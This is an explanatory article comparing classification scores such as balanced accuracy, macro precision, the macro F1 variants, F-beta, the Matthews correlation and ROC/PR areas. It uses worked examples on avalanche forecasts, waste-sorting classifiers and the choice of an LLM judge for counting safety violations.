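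Ebert and Milne mention a more serious difficulty themselves. They say the index weights errors "in a principled way", but add that this feature would become a liability for severe events that are very common. The weighting therefore depends on rarity, and the index meets their third requirement only because they apply it to rare events. The formula does not include severity, so an avalanche that buries a road counts the same as one that stops in an empty valley if each is a single event in the table.

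Ebert and Milne apply Peirce's index to a method that forecasts avalanches by finding similar past days and counting how many had an avalanche. Someone has to choose the threshold, the count at which a warning is issued. On the Swiss data, accuracy would be highest with no warnings at all, because fewer than a third of warnings came true whatever the threshold. Peirce's index is highest at a threshold of two for Switzerland and three for Scotland, while the Heidke score is highest at three and five. Ebert and Milne prefer the lower thresholds because they lead to fewer misses, and they accept more overforecasting as a result. They say that how much overforecasting is too much depends on the kind of event and on how the public reacts.

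The Swiss data had avalanches on 7% of days and the Scottish data on 20%. By the formula above, a missed avalanche counts as much as 13 false alarms in Switzerland and 4 in Scotland. These ratios depend only on how often avalanches occurred, although the actual harm from misses and false alarms may also differ between the two countries.

The weight that balanced accuracy gives a miss also depends on how the forecaster divides up the map. Ebert and Milne point out that an event becomes rarer as the forecast area shrinks, and that overforecasting then tends to increase. If Finley had split each of his districts in two and each tornado had hit only one half, he would have had 51 tornado occasions out of 5,606. A miss would then have counted as much as 109 false alarms instead of 54, even though the tornadoes and the damage were the same.

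### Choosing a judge for language models

Balanced accuracy has a new use in tests of language models. Developers often want to know which of two models breaks a safety rule more frequently, so they collect thousands of answers and have a third program, the judge, decide which ones are violations. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that developers should choose the judge by its balanced accuracy on answers with known labels.

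Their argument doesn't rely on costs. If a share x of a model's answers are violations, the judge will flag the share

y = recall × x + false alarm rate × (1 − x)

For two models whose true violation rates differ by Δx, the flagged shares differ by

Δy = (recall − false alarm rate) × Δx = J × Δx

The difference the judge measures between any two models is the true difference multiplied by J. If J is 0.6, a true gap of 10 percentage points is measured as 6. A judge with a higher J preserves more of the gap, and balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as J.

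The formula is right, but choosing the better judge also requires knowing how much random variation each one produces. With unlimited answers, any judge with a positive J would rank the models correctly, however much it shrank the gap between them. A small J is a problem because random variation can hide a small gap. That variation is proportional to the square root of y(1 − y), so a judge that flags fewer answers usually produces less of it. The number of answers needed to detect a small gap is therefore proportional to y(1 − y)/J².

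Collot and colleagues present two real cases, each with 1,000 labelled answers and a choice between two judges. Adding the noise to their figures gives this:

| Case | Judge | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Share flagged | y(1 − y)/J² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.3% positive | A | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 19.6% | 0.42 |
| 8.3% positive | B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 11.6% | 0.43 |
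| 20% positive | A | 0.25 | 0.975 | 0.61 | 7% | 1.29 |
| 20% positive | B | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 4% | 0.96 |

The paper calls judge A the correct choice in both cases. In the first, using A instead of B saves less than 2% of the answers, despite A's clear lead in balanced accuracy. In the second, A would need about a third more answers than B to detect the same gap between two models with rates near 20%. Choosing the judge with the higher accuracy would therefore give the more useful judge, B, in the second case, although the paper calls that choice wrong.

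Collot and colleagues also ran a simulation with noise. In each of 100,000 rounds, they drew three judges and five models at random and checked whether each measure picked the judge that ranked the models best. Balanced accuracy picked that judge in 75% of rounds, macro F1 in 71%, accuracy in 68% and F1 in 62%. When violations were rarer in the labelled set, accuracy picked the best judge much less often, while balanced accuracy did only slightly worse.

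The simulation is better evidence than the two cases, but its judges are unusual. Their recall and false alarm rates are drawn independently, each anywhere between 0 and 1, so half of the judges are worse than guessing, and balanced accuracy is very good at exposing those. Developers more often have to choose between two decent judges, one that catches more and one that raises fewer false alarms, and the simulation is less informative about that choice. The paper also assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every model, though it acknowledges that judges sometimes favour answers from related models.

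The discussion so far is about counting violations, which is a different job from blocking them. Collot and colleagues note that safety teams may care most about recall. In the first case, judge A caught 16 more violations than judge B but raised 64 more false alarms, so it would be the better filter for those 1,000 answers if a miss were more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If only one answer in 1,000 were a violation, the same error rates would give judge A about 360 more false alarms for each additional violation it caught. Balanced accuracy would still be 0.81 for judge A and 0.75 for judge B.

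## How do macro precision and macro F1 differ from macro recall?

Macro recall, which is the same as balanced accuracy, averages the share of each true class that a classifier finds. Macro precision averages the share of the classifier's answers for each class that are correct, so it shows how far to trust those answers, which macro recall doesn't. Macro F1 combines precision and recall. Macro precision and macro F1 can each rank two classifiers in the opposite order to macro recall.

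Suppose a waste plant tests two classifiers on 900 ordinary items, 80 electronic items and 20 lithium batteries. Each row below is a true class and each column is an answer:

| True class | A: ordinary | A: electronic | A: battery | B: ordinary | B: electronic | B: battery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 890 | 8 | 2 | 840 | 15 | 45 |
| Electronic | 12 | 68 | 0 | 10 | 62 | 8 |
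| Battery | 8 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 19 |

A misses 12 of the 20 batteries and B misses only one, but B wrongly labels 53 items as batteries, compared with 2 for A.

Recall divides a correct count by its row total, and precision divides it by its column total. B's recall on batteries is 19/20, or 95%, and its precision is 19/72, or 26%. The F1 of a class is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which is closer to the smaller number:

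| | A: recall | A: precision | A: F1 | B: recall | B: precision | B: F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.983 | 0.933 | 0.987 | 0.959 |
| Electronic | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.775 | 0.805 | 0.790 |
| Battery | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.533 | 0.950 | 0.264 | 0.413 |
| Mean (macro score) | 0.746 | 0.876 | 0.789 | 0.886 | 0.685 | 0.721 |

B wins on macro recall. A wins on macro precision, on macro F1 and on accuracy (0.966 to 0.921).

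### What macro precision rewards

Macro precision is the plain average of the precisions of all classes:

macro precision = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / n

Opitz interprets macro precision as a two-step draw, like the one for macro recall but starting from the answers. The first step picks one of the three answers at random, and the second picks a random item that received that answer. The chance that the answer is right is 88% for A and 69% for B.

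A classifier can raise this score by giving the rare answer only when it is nearly certain. Suppose A answered "battery" just once, correctly, and called the other nine items "ordinary". Its precision on batteries would be perfect and its macro precision would rise from 0.876 to 0.940, but it would miss 19 batteries instead of 12.

### Two scores called macro F1

The macro F1 in the table is the mean of the classes' F1 scores. Some papers use the same name for the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, call the two "averaged F1" and "F1 of averages":

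averaged F1 = (F1₁ + F1₂ + … + F1ₙ) / n

F1 of averages = 2 × macro precision × macro recall / (macro precision + macro recall)

| | Averaged F1 | F1 of averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.789 | 0.806 |
| B | 0.721 | 0.773 |

The averaged F1 combines each class's precision only with that class's recall, so B's low precision on batteries lowers its F1 there despite its excellent recall. The F1 of averages averages precision across the classes before combining it with recall, so B's good precision on the other two classes partly makes up for its low precision on batteries. A still scores higher on the F1 of averages, but its lead is half as large.

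Opitz and Burst prove that the F1 of averages is never lower than the averaged F1 and that the gap can get arbitrarily close to 0.5, or to a slightly lower limit when the number of classes is odd (0.444 for three). The gap is large when some classes have high precision and low recall while others have the reverse. We can read one of their examples as a hazard detector that catches all 100 hazards but also raises an alarm on 10,000 of 10,100 harmless items. Hazardous items have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01, and harmless items have a recall of 0.01 and a precision of 1. Both classes have an F1 of 0.02, so the averaged F1 is also 0.02, but the F1 of averages is 0.505.

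The second formula therefore gives inflated scores to classifiers with lopsided errors. A detector that raises far too few alarms can benefit just as much as one that raises far too many, because swapping the rows and columns of a confusion matrix exchanges each class's precision and recall, which leaves both macro F1 scores unchanged. Swapping B's rows and columns, for example, gives a classifier that misses 53 of 72 batteries and wrongly answers "battery" once, and it would get the same two macro F1 scores as B.

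Opitz and Burst call the F1 of averages misleadingly high for such classifiers and recommend the averaged F1. Opitz later showed that random guessing among n classes scores 1/n on the F1 of averages. With two classes that is 0.5, so the example's score of 0.505 correctly places the detector just above guessing, but a reader could still mistake it for a mediocre but usable score. The two formulas can also disagree about which of two classifiers is better. In another of Opitz and Burst's examples, making a classifier favour one class raises the F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 and lowers the averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48.

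In less extreme simulations, with mildly unequal classes, the gap was at most about two percentage points. Opitz and Burst also state that the two scores agree only if every class's precision equals its recall, but the classifier that always answers "ordinary" is an exception. It has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1 on ordinary items and gets every other item wrong. If its undefined precisions count as zero, as they do in the paper, it scores 0.316 on both formulas.

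A paper's wording does not always show which macro F1 formula it used. *L-VITeX* (2024), a paper on recognizing terrain, describes macro F1 as the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall, but prints the formula for the averaged F1. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020), an overview of such scores, also defines macro F1 as the harmonic mean of the two averages, but its printed formula has stray exponents in the denominator. Taken literally, that formula would give A a macro F1 of 0.527 instead of 0.806.

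### Micro F1, weighted F1 and F-beta

To compute micro F1, we add up the hits, misses and false positives of all classes and calculate a single F1 from the totals. When every item has one true class and gets one answer, micro F1 equals accuracy. Each error is a miss for the true class and a false positive for the class in the answer, so total misses equal total false positives. A has 966 hits and 34 errors, so its micro precision, micro recall and micro F1 are all 966/1,000.

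*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on four datasets. On a dataset of seven forest types, micro F1 was 0.892 and macro F1 was 0.843, because the classifier did worse on the rarer types. On a dataset of dry beans, macro F1 was slightly higher than micro F1, so macro F1 isn't always lower when classes differ in size.

Micro F1 stops equaling accuracy if the designer leaves a class out. The software library scikit-learn allows this, and its *f1_score* page suggests it for excluding a "negative class". Without the ordinary class, micro F1 is 0.80 for A and 0.65 for B, well below their accuracies, because the many correct "ordinary" answers no longer count.

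Weighted F1 averages the classes' F1 scores in proportion to class size. Ordinary items get 90% of the weight here and batteries 2%, so A scores 0.964 and B 0.935, close to their accuracies. According to scikit-learn's documentation, weighted F1 may not lie between precision and recall. For example, A's weighted F1 (0.9637) is below both its weighted precision (0.9642) and its weighted recall (0.9660). Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy.

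F-beta lets the designer decide how much recall should count. yardstick's *Precision* page, part of the documentation for a package in the statistics language R, gives the formula

Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1 this is F1, and a larger β favours recall. Written in counts, it is

Fβ = (1 + β²) × hits / ((1 + β²) × hits + β² × misses + false positives)

F2 therefore weights a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm. On batteries, A's F2 is 0.444 and B's is 0.625, which reverses their order on F1. B also has the higher F2 averaged over the three classes, 0.783 to 0.760. On batteries alone, B is ahead for any β above about 1.3.

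Catching one more battery offsets (1 + β²)/Fβ − 1 additional false positives in Fβ. This number isn't simply β², because the catch adds a hit as well as removing a miss. Starting from A, it is 2.75 for F1 and 10.25 for F2. B catches 11 more batteries than A and makes 51 more false positives, or 4.6 per extra catch, so A has the higher F1 and B has the higher F2. The number of false positives that one more catch offsets falls as the classifier's Fβ rises.

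When precision and recall are nearly equal, β has little effect on the F-score. Liu and colleagues recommend F2 for medical diagnosis and illustrate it with a breast cancer classifier that has a precision of 0.958 and a recall of 0.948. Its F1 is 0.953 and its F2 is 0.950. They think F2 reflects the missed cancers more clearly, but it is only 0.003 lower than F1.

### Why precision and F1 change with prevalence

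As an earlier section showed, precision falls when a hazard becomes rarer, because there are more harmless items to set off false alarms. Recall stays the same, but F1 falls too because it includes precision. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) writes the F1 of one class in terms of its recall, its specificity and its prevalence p:

F1 = 2 / (2 + ((1 − specificity) × (1 − p)/p + 1 − recall) / recall)

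As p approaches zero, (1 − p)/p grows without limit. Unless specificity is perfect, F1 falls towards zero, even if recall and specificity stay the same.

To see what this does to A and B, keep their error rates within each class and change only the number of items:

| Ordinary, electronic, battery | Macro recall: A, B | Macro precision: A, B | Averaged F1: A, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9,000, 80, 20 | 0.746, 0.886 | 0.577, 0.444 | 0.638, 0.489 |
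| 900, 80, 20 | 0.746, 0.886 | 0.876, 0.685 | 0.789, 0.721 |
| Equal numbers | 0.746, 0.886 | 0.813, 0.895 | 0.725, 0.885 |

If the classes were equal in size, B would score higher than A on all three measures. If the test had only about 300 ordinary items along with the 80 electronic items and 20 batteries, the two would tie on macro F1. A's higher macro F1 therefore depends partly on how many ordinary items the plant included.

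Macro F1 gives each class the same weight in the average, but each class's F1 score depends on how common the other classes are. Opitz therefore concludes that macro F1 does not treat classes equally in the strict sense, although many researchers choose it because they expect it to. For example, *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), which predicts how severe injuries in car crashes will be, says that macro F1 "gives equal importance to all classes". The paper also reports balanced accuracy and separate recall scores for the rare injury classes, which don't depend on how common each class is.

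For test collections in which hazards are more common than in real use, *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives a correction for precision:

adjusted precision = a × hits / (a × hits + b × false positives)

Here a is the real prevalence divided by the prevalence in the test, and b is the same ratio for all other items. Batteries make up 2% of the items in the plant's test. If household waste contains one battery per 1,000 items, then a = 0.001/0.02 = 0.05 and b = 0.999/0.98 ≈ 1.02. B's precision on batteries drops from 26% to 1.7%, and A's from 80% to 16%. This assumes that the mix of ordinary and electronic items stays the same and that they are no easier or harder to classify than in the test.

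Opitz describes how to estimate a class's precision at a new site with no labelled items, by multiplying its recall from the old test by its expected prevalence and dividing by the share of items the classifier assigns to that class. If B answers "battery" for 5.5% of household waste, its precision there is again about 1.7% (0.95 × 0.001/0.055). An old precision figure can't be used in the same way to predict recall at the new site, which is a good reason to publish the recall of each class.

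### Five properties compared

Macro recall has all five properties in Opitz's analysis, and the other scores have fewer. The table also includes Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which both measure how much a classifier's answers agree with the truth beyond what chance would produce.

| Score | Adding an error never raises it | Depends on which class an error falls in | Is an average over classes | Unaffected by prevalence | Score for guessing |
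| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Yes | No | No | No | No fixed limit |
| Macro recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Always 1/n |
| Macro precision | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Always 1/n |
| Averaged F1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | At most 1/n |
| F1 of averages | Yes | Yes | No | No | Always 1/n |
| Weighted F1 | No | Yes | No | No | No fixed limit |
| Kappa, Matthews | No | Yes | No | No | Always 0 |

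An additional error can raise weighted F1. For example, if a classifier labels all 100 batteries in a test correctly but calls all 200 electronic items ordinary, its weighted F1 is 0.3333. If the test includes one more battery and the classifier calls that ordinary too, the score rises to 0.3339. The missed battery slightly lowers the F1 for batteries, but it also increases the weight of that class, the only one on which the classifier does well.

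The last column shows why a low averaged F1 is hard to interpret. On the waste test, guessing each class equally often gives an averaged F1 of 0.218, while guessing "ordinary" 90% of the time, "electronic" 8% and "battery" 2% gives 0.333. Both strategies give a macro recall of 0.333. The averaged F1 is higher when guesses match the actual class sizes, and Opitz sees this mixture of accuracy and equal class weights as a possible reason for its popularity.

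### One contest, several possible winners

To see how much the choice matters in practice, Opitz rescored a 2017 contest in classifying the sentiment of tweets as positive, negative or neutral. It was part of SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions. The organizers ranked 37 systems by macro recall and declared two joint winners. These are the top five, with scores in percent:

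| Team | Macro recall (official) | Accuracy | Macro precision | Averaged F1 | F1 of averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DataStories | 68.1 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 65.4 | 66.8 |
| BB_twtr | 68.1 | 65.8 | 67.4 | 66.0 | 67.8 |
| LIA | 67.6 | 66.1 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 66.9 |
| Senti17 | 67.4 | 65.2 | 64.9 | 65.1 | 66.1 |
| NNEMBs | 66.9 | 66.4 | 65.4 | 66.0 | 66.1 |

NNEMBs came fifth officially but had the highest accuracy and tied with two other teams for the best averaged F1. DataStories, a joint winner, had the lowest accuracy of the five. BB_twtr alone had the best F1 of averages. The teams were so close that small differences in scoring were bound to reorder them. A contest with a clear leader would be less sensitive to such differences.

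Opitz makes a case for NNEMBs because its recalls on the three classes are similar, between 64% and 70%, while BB_twtr's range from 51% to 88%. Similar recalls are useful if nobody knows which kinds of tweets will be common, but they are less useful in a hazard detector. If the class with 88% recall were the dangerous one, BB_twtr might well be the better choice.

Opitz also read 42 overview papers from five recent years of SemEval to see how organizers justify their scores. Macro F1 was the most common choice. Only 10 papers gave a formula. Thirty-one gave no argument for their choice or just a stock phrase such as "as is standard", and six gave a weak one, such as that the classes were imbalanced. That leaves five with a sensible argument. (Opitz prints 10.9% for this last group, but five out of 42 is 11.9%, which also makes the percentages add up to 100.)

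If a contest doesn't give its formula for macro F1, entrants may not know which version to aim for. One team in a 2023 contest reported that it trained and validated its system without realizing that the organizers computed macro F1 from the averages of precision and recall.

### Classes that are never predicted or never occur

If a classifier never answers "battery", its precision on batteries is zero divided by zero. Programs handle this differently when they compute the macro average. By default, scikit-learn's *precision_recall_fscore_support* counts an undefined precision as 0 and prints a warning, but users can tell it to count 1 instead or to leave the class out. Yardstick leaves the class out, also with a warning.

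For a classifier that answers "ordinary" for all 1,000 items in the waste test, two of the three precisions are undefined:

| Undefined precision | Macro precision |
| --- | --- |
| Counts as 0 | 0.300 |
| Left out | 0.900 |
| Counts as 1 | 0.967 |

Classifier A, which finds eight batteries and most of the electronic items, has a macro precision of 0.876. Under two of the three conventions, this is lower than the macro precision of a classifier that never finds anything. Macro recall does not have this problem because every class in the test has true members, so the second classifier's macro recall is 0.333 in any program.

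Recall is undefined for a class with no true members in the test, which can easily happen when a hazard is rare and the test is small. Yardstick (2025) drops such a class from macro recall and warns the user. In a GitHub discussion, Sebastiani pointed out that scikit-learn's definition of balanced accuracy did not cover this case, and that counting the missing recall as 1 gives a different result from ignoring it. Sebastiani suggested replacing the score with a variant that equals balanced accuracy in ordinary cases and is also defined when a class is empty.

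Macro F1 has a similar problem if a class occurs neither in the truth nor in the answers. By default, scikit-learn averages only over classes that appear in at least one of the two. If the user supplies a fixed list of classes, a class that appears in neither still counts, with an F1 of 0. Baygin and colleagues show that the same predictions can have a macro F1 of 0.667 with the default and 0.444 with a fixed list of three classes.

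With the default, a few predictions can also change macro F1 sharply. Suppose the plant tests A on the 900 ordinary and 80 electronic items but no batteries. A wrongly predicts "battery" twice, so the average includes batteries with an F1 of 0, and macro F1 is 0.620. If A had labeled those two items "ordinary", the average would cover only two classes and macro F1 would be 0.930.

The evaluation tools for PyTorch, a machine learning library, also ignore classes with no true members and no predictions when they compute macro F1. But their default is micro F1, according to PyTorch's *torcheval.metrics.functional.multiclass_f1_score* page, so a designer who computes a waste sorter's F1 score without choosing an average will get its accuracy.

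## Where do these averages mislead, and would another score do better?

In the waste test, macro recall ranks classifier B above classifier A, which is the right order if a missed battery can start a fire. But it can't tell B from a third classifier, C, which misses five batteries where B misses one:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary items right (of 900) | 890 | 840 | 873 |
| Electronic items right (of 80) | 68 | 62 | 75 |
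| Batteries right (of 20) | 8 | 19 | 15 |
| Other items wrongly called batteries | 2 | 53 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 0.966 | 0.921 | 0.963 |
| Macro recall | 0.746 | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| Total cost | 6,022 | 578 | 2,532 |

The last row assumes that a missed battery does 500 units of harm and any other error does 1. The 500 is invented for illustration. By this measure, C does more than four times as much harm as B. A program that answered "battery" for all 1,000 items would do 980 units of harm, less than A or C.

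The order of B and C doesn't depend on the exact figure. C misses four more batteries than B and makes 46 fewer other errors, so B is better whenever a missed battery is more than 11.5 times as bad as another error.

### How an average hides missed hazards

B and C tie because C's better recall on the harmless classes makes up for the extra batteries it misses. C misses four more batteries than B, which lowers its battery recall by 20 percentage points. But it gets 13 more electronic items and 33 more ordinary items right, which raises its recall on those classes by about 16 and nearly 4 points, almost exactly offsetting the loss. In this test, one missed battery lowers macro recall as much as 4 misclassified electronic items or 45 misclassified ordinary ones.

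*Prevalence-Insensitive Evaluation of Diagnostic Systems Under Class Imbalance* (Aguilar-Ruiz, 2025) gives a more extreme example. A classifier makes no errors on three common classes but recognizes only 16 of the 100 members of a rare fourth class. Its macro recall is still 0.79, and its accuracy is 0.958.

The number of classes matters too. Each class's recall has a weight of 1/n, so every harmless class that a designer adds makes the hazard count for less. Suppose a classifier misses every battery and gets everything else right:

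| Number of classes | Macro recall |
| --- | --- |
| 2 (battery, everything else) | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.667 |
| 12 | 0.917 |
| 100 | 0.990 |

If the plant divided its ordinary items into more classes, such as paper, glass and textiles, this useless battery detector would score higher while letting through the same batteries. Rescaling the score so that guessing gets 0 doesn't solve the problem, since the version with 12 classes would still score 0.91. Splitting batteries into several types would instead lower the score. In the 2024 FungiCLEF competition, 49 of the 1,604 species in the training data were poisonous, so together they would have a weight of about 3% in a macro recall over all those species.

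Macro recall also doesn't depend on which wrong label a classifier gives. Suppose two mushroom classifiers each recognize 90 of 100 death caps. The first labels the remaining ten "destroying angel", which is also deadly, and the second labels them "field mushroom", which is edible. Both have a recall of 90% on death caps, but only the second classifier's mistakes would lead someone to eat a death cap.

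An easy fix is to merge all the hazardous classes before computing recall, so that any hazardous answer to a hazardous item counts as a catch. But this ignores confusions between hazards, which is too generous if each hazard needs its own treatment, as when bites from different snakes need different antivenoms. Mistaken harmless answers can also differ in their consequences. Of the 12 batteries A missed, it called four "electronic" and eight "ordinary". If workers take electronic items apart by hand, they may well find those four batteries before anything crushes them. A single cost of 500 for every missed battery would then be too crude.

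Finally, a detector can have high balanced accuracy and very low precision. The detector from an earlier section with one true alarm in 102 has a balanced accuracy of 0.99. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a guide to choosing scores for medical image analysis, describes a detector that finds 10 of 11 hazards and raises 100 false alarms on 10,100 harmless items. Its balanced accuracy is 0.95 and its precision is 9%. The guide points out that if such a detector were used in a breast cancer screening program, more than 90% of the resulting biopsies would be unnecessary.

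A cancer detector whose alarms are false nine times in ten is still worth using if a missed cancer is more than ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Its balanced accuracy of 0.95 is misleading because a reader who sees that score would not expect so many of the alarms to be false.

### Stricter averages and the worst class

The geometric and harmonic means let good classes compensate for bad ones less than the ordinary mean does. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of the n recalls. The harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Both equal the ordinary mean when all recalls are the same and fall below it when they differ. The strictest choice is to report only the lowest recall.

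| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary mean of recalls | 0.746 | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| Geometric mean | 0.695 | 0.882 | 0.880 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.640 | 0.879 | 0.874 |
| Lowest recall | 0.400 | 0.775 | 0.750 |

Aguilar-Ruiz recommends the harmonic mean of the recalls for safety-critical diagnosis because a single class with low recall pulls it down sharply. In the example with four classes, it is 0.43. Aguilar-Ruiz also tests a classifier that identifies 35 types of cancer from genetic data, with between 25 and 996 samples per type. Accuracy is 0.906, the ordinary mean of the recalls is 0.795 and the harmonic mean is 0.658, a sign that the classifier does poorly on some types.

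These scores do reveal A's weakness, but they barely separate B from C, and B's small lead has little to do with batteries. B's worst class is electronic items, where its recall is 0.775, while C's worst class is batteries. If B got one more electronic item wrong, C would be ahead on all three means. If B got three more wrong, C would also have the higher worst-class recall, while still missing five times as many batteries as B. A stricter average gives more weight to whichever class has the lowest recall, which may not be the dangerous one.

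Stricter means don't fully prevent dilution either. Aguilar-Ruiz proves an upper bound on the harmonic mean when some classes are weak. With 35 classes, a single class with a recall of about 10% keeps the mean below 0.80, even if the other 34 are perfect. The paper presents this sensitivity as a strength, but a classifier could still miss 89% of one deadly class and score 0.81. If the score were instead the lowest recall of any class, it would be 0.11 regardless of the number of classes.

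The strict scores are also sensitive to noise. If a class has only a few test items and the classifier happens to miss them all, the geometric and harmonic means are both zero. Aguilar-Ruiz accepts that milder averages may be preferable when labels are scarce or unreliable.

Scoring each classifier by its lowest recall among the hazardous classes would avoid most of these problems. In the waste test, A would score 0.40, B 0.95 and C 0.75. Like any recall, this score should still be reported with a count of false alarms.

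### The Matthews correlation

Other researchers see low precision as the main problem and recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient. For two classes it is

MCC = (hits × correct negatives − false alarms × misses) / √(alarms × hazardous items × harmless items × non-alarms)

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the true labels and the classifier's answers when both are written as 0 and 1. It ranges from −1 to 1, and random guessing gets 0 on average.

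Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) argue in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* that the MCC should be the default score. An MCC close to 1 guarantees that recall, specificity, precision and the share of "harmless" answers that are correct are all high. High balanced accuracy guarantees high recall and specificity, but only at least one of the other two. In one of their examples, a test finds 100 of 101 sick people but also flags 5,000 of 99,900 healthy ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.97, but its MCC is only 0.14 because about 2% of the positive results are correct.

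Even so, Chicco and colleagues suggest that the test could select people for further examination, because a positive result makes illness 19 times as likely as before and a negative result almost rules it out. Most hazard detectors do the same kind of screening, and the low correlation doesn't show that the test is useful for it.

They also list cases where balanced accuracy is more suitable, such as comparing results from different datasets. A classifier with a recall and specificity of 0.7 has a Matthews correlation of 0.4 if half of the items are positive, while a better one, with 0.8 for both, gets only 0.3 if 5% are positive. More importantly, they recommend the Matthews correlation for problems in which both classes matter equally, so by their own account it is not meant for a detector whose misses are much worse than its false alarms.

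The waste test shows what happens if someone uses it anyway. Treating batteries as one class and everything else as the other gives these values:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batteries missed | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Recall − false alarm rate (J) | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

B comes last, behind a classifier that misses 12 of 20 batteries. The reason is visible in a formula that both Chicco and colleagues and Ferrer derive:

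MCC = J × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

Here p is the share of items that are hazardous and q is the share that set off an alarm. In the waste test, p is 2%. B raises an alarm for 7.2% of items, so the square root multiplies its J by 0.54. A raises an alarm for only 1%, so the square root multiplies its J by 1.41.

Ferrer objects to this factor. Among classifiers with the same J, the Matthews correlation is higher for those that give one answer much more often than the other, and how often a classifier gives an answer is neither good nor bad in itself. Ferrer's tables include two classifiers tested on 100 items of a rare class and 900 others. Taking the rare class as the hazard, the first catches all 100 hazards but raises 90 false alarms, while the second misses ten hazards and raises no false alarms. Both have a J of 0.9, but the first has a Matthews correlation of 0.69 and the second 0.94.

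The factor has some justification, because when hazards are rare, fewer alarms at the same J mean higher precision, which supporters of the Matthews correlation want to reward. But the factor also makes false alarms count more heavily relative to missed hazards, by an amount nobody chose, and this is usually the wrong direction for a hazard detector.

### Why no score has every wanted property

Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2021), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, list properties that a general-purpose score should have and prove that, with two classes, no score can have all of them. Three of the properties conflict:

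- **Monotonicity.** Correcting an error always raises the score.
- **Constant baseline.** Random answers get the same score on average, however many alarms they include.
- **Distance.** The shortfall from a perfect score behaves like a distance between two sets of labels. It is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third set is never shorter than the direct route.

The proof needs only a few forecasts. Suppose one of n items is hazardous. Let x be the shortfall of a forecast with one miss and one false alarm, y the shortfall with one hit and one false alarm, and z the shortfall with one miss and two false alarms.

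A program that places one alarm at random hits the hazard with probability 1/n, so its average shortfall is (n − 1)x/n. With two random alarms the probability is 2/n, and the average shortfall is (2y + (n − 2)z)/n. A constant baseline makes these equal:

(n − 1)x = 2y + (n − 2)z

Next, compare two sets of labels that each mark a different single item as hazardous. The distance between them is x. Each is at a distance of y from the set that marks both items, so a detour through that set has length 2y, and x can be at most 2y. Replacing 2y with x in the equation gives

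(n − 1)x ≥ x + (n − 2)z

and therefore x ≥ z. But the forecast behind z has one more false alarm than the forecast behind x, so monotonicity requires z to be larger than x, a contradiction.

This theorem is less discouraging for hazard detectors, because a score for them is better off without the distance property. A distance is the same in both directions, so it stays unchanged when the true labels and the answers are swapped. That swap turns every miss into a false alarm, so the two errors must count equally. Class symmetry, another property on the list, requires the score to stay the same when the classes exchange names, so a score that has it does not reflect which class is dangerous. Balanced accuracy has every property on the list except distance and the symmetry between labels and answers. With two classes, the Matthews correlation lacks only distance.

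Gösgens and colleagues also measured how often scores rank classifiers differently in practice, using rain forecasts from the Russian service Yandex.Weather. They created six forecasters by applying six different thresholds to the model's estimated probability of rain. Accuracy and balanced accuracy ranked pairs of these forecasters differently in 96.5% of comparisons. Higher thresholds scored better on accuracy, and lower ones scored better on balanced accuracy. The Matthews correlation ranked pairs differently from accuracy in 44% of comparisons and from balanced accuracy in 52%.

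### Areas under curves

All these scores describe a classifier at one threshold, but some researchers prefer to judge it across every threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The Epic sepsis model got 63% on this measure. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Random scores give an area under it equal to the prevalence, whereas they give 0.5 under the ROC curve.

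People disagree about whether to use the area under the ROC curve or the area under the precision-recall curve when the hazard is rare. *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* (2026) tests 20 combinations of classifier and training method on each of three datasets, in which between 0.17% and about 3% of cases are positive. It finds that ROC areas are close together near the top of the scale, even for poor classifiers. It also cites earlier work by Saito and Rehmsmeier on biomedical data, where the ROC area varied by less than 0.02 between conditions while the precision-recall area varied by more than 0.50.

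The effect is real, but the paper wrongly attributes it to comparisons between pairs of negative items, which it says dominate the area. The area compares only positive items with negative ones. A better explanation is that a tiny change in the false alarm rate can mean a great many alarms. If we draw the ROC curve of the detector with one true alarm in 102 as two straight lines through its single operating point, the area equals its balanced accuracy. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% then raises the area only from 0.990 to 0.9945, although each alarm becomes about nine times as likely to be true.

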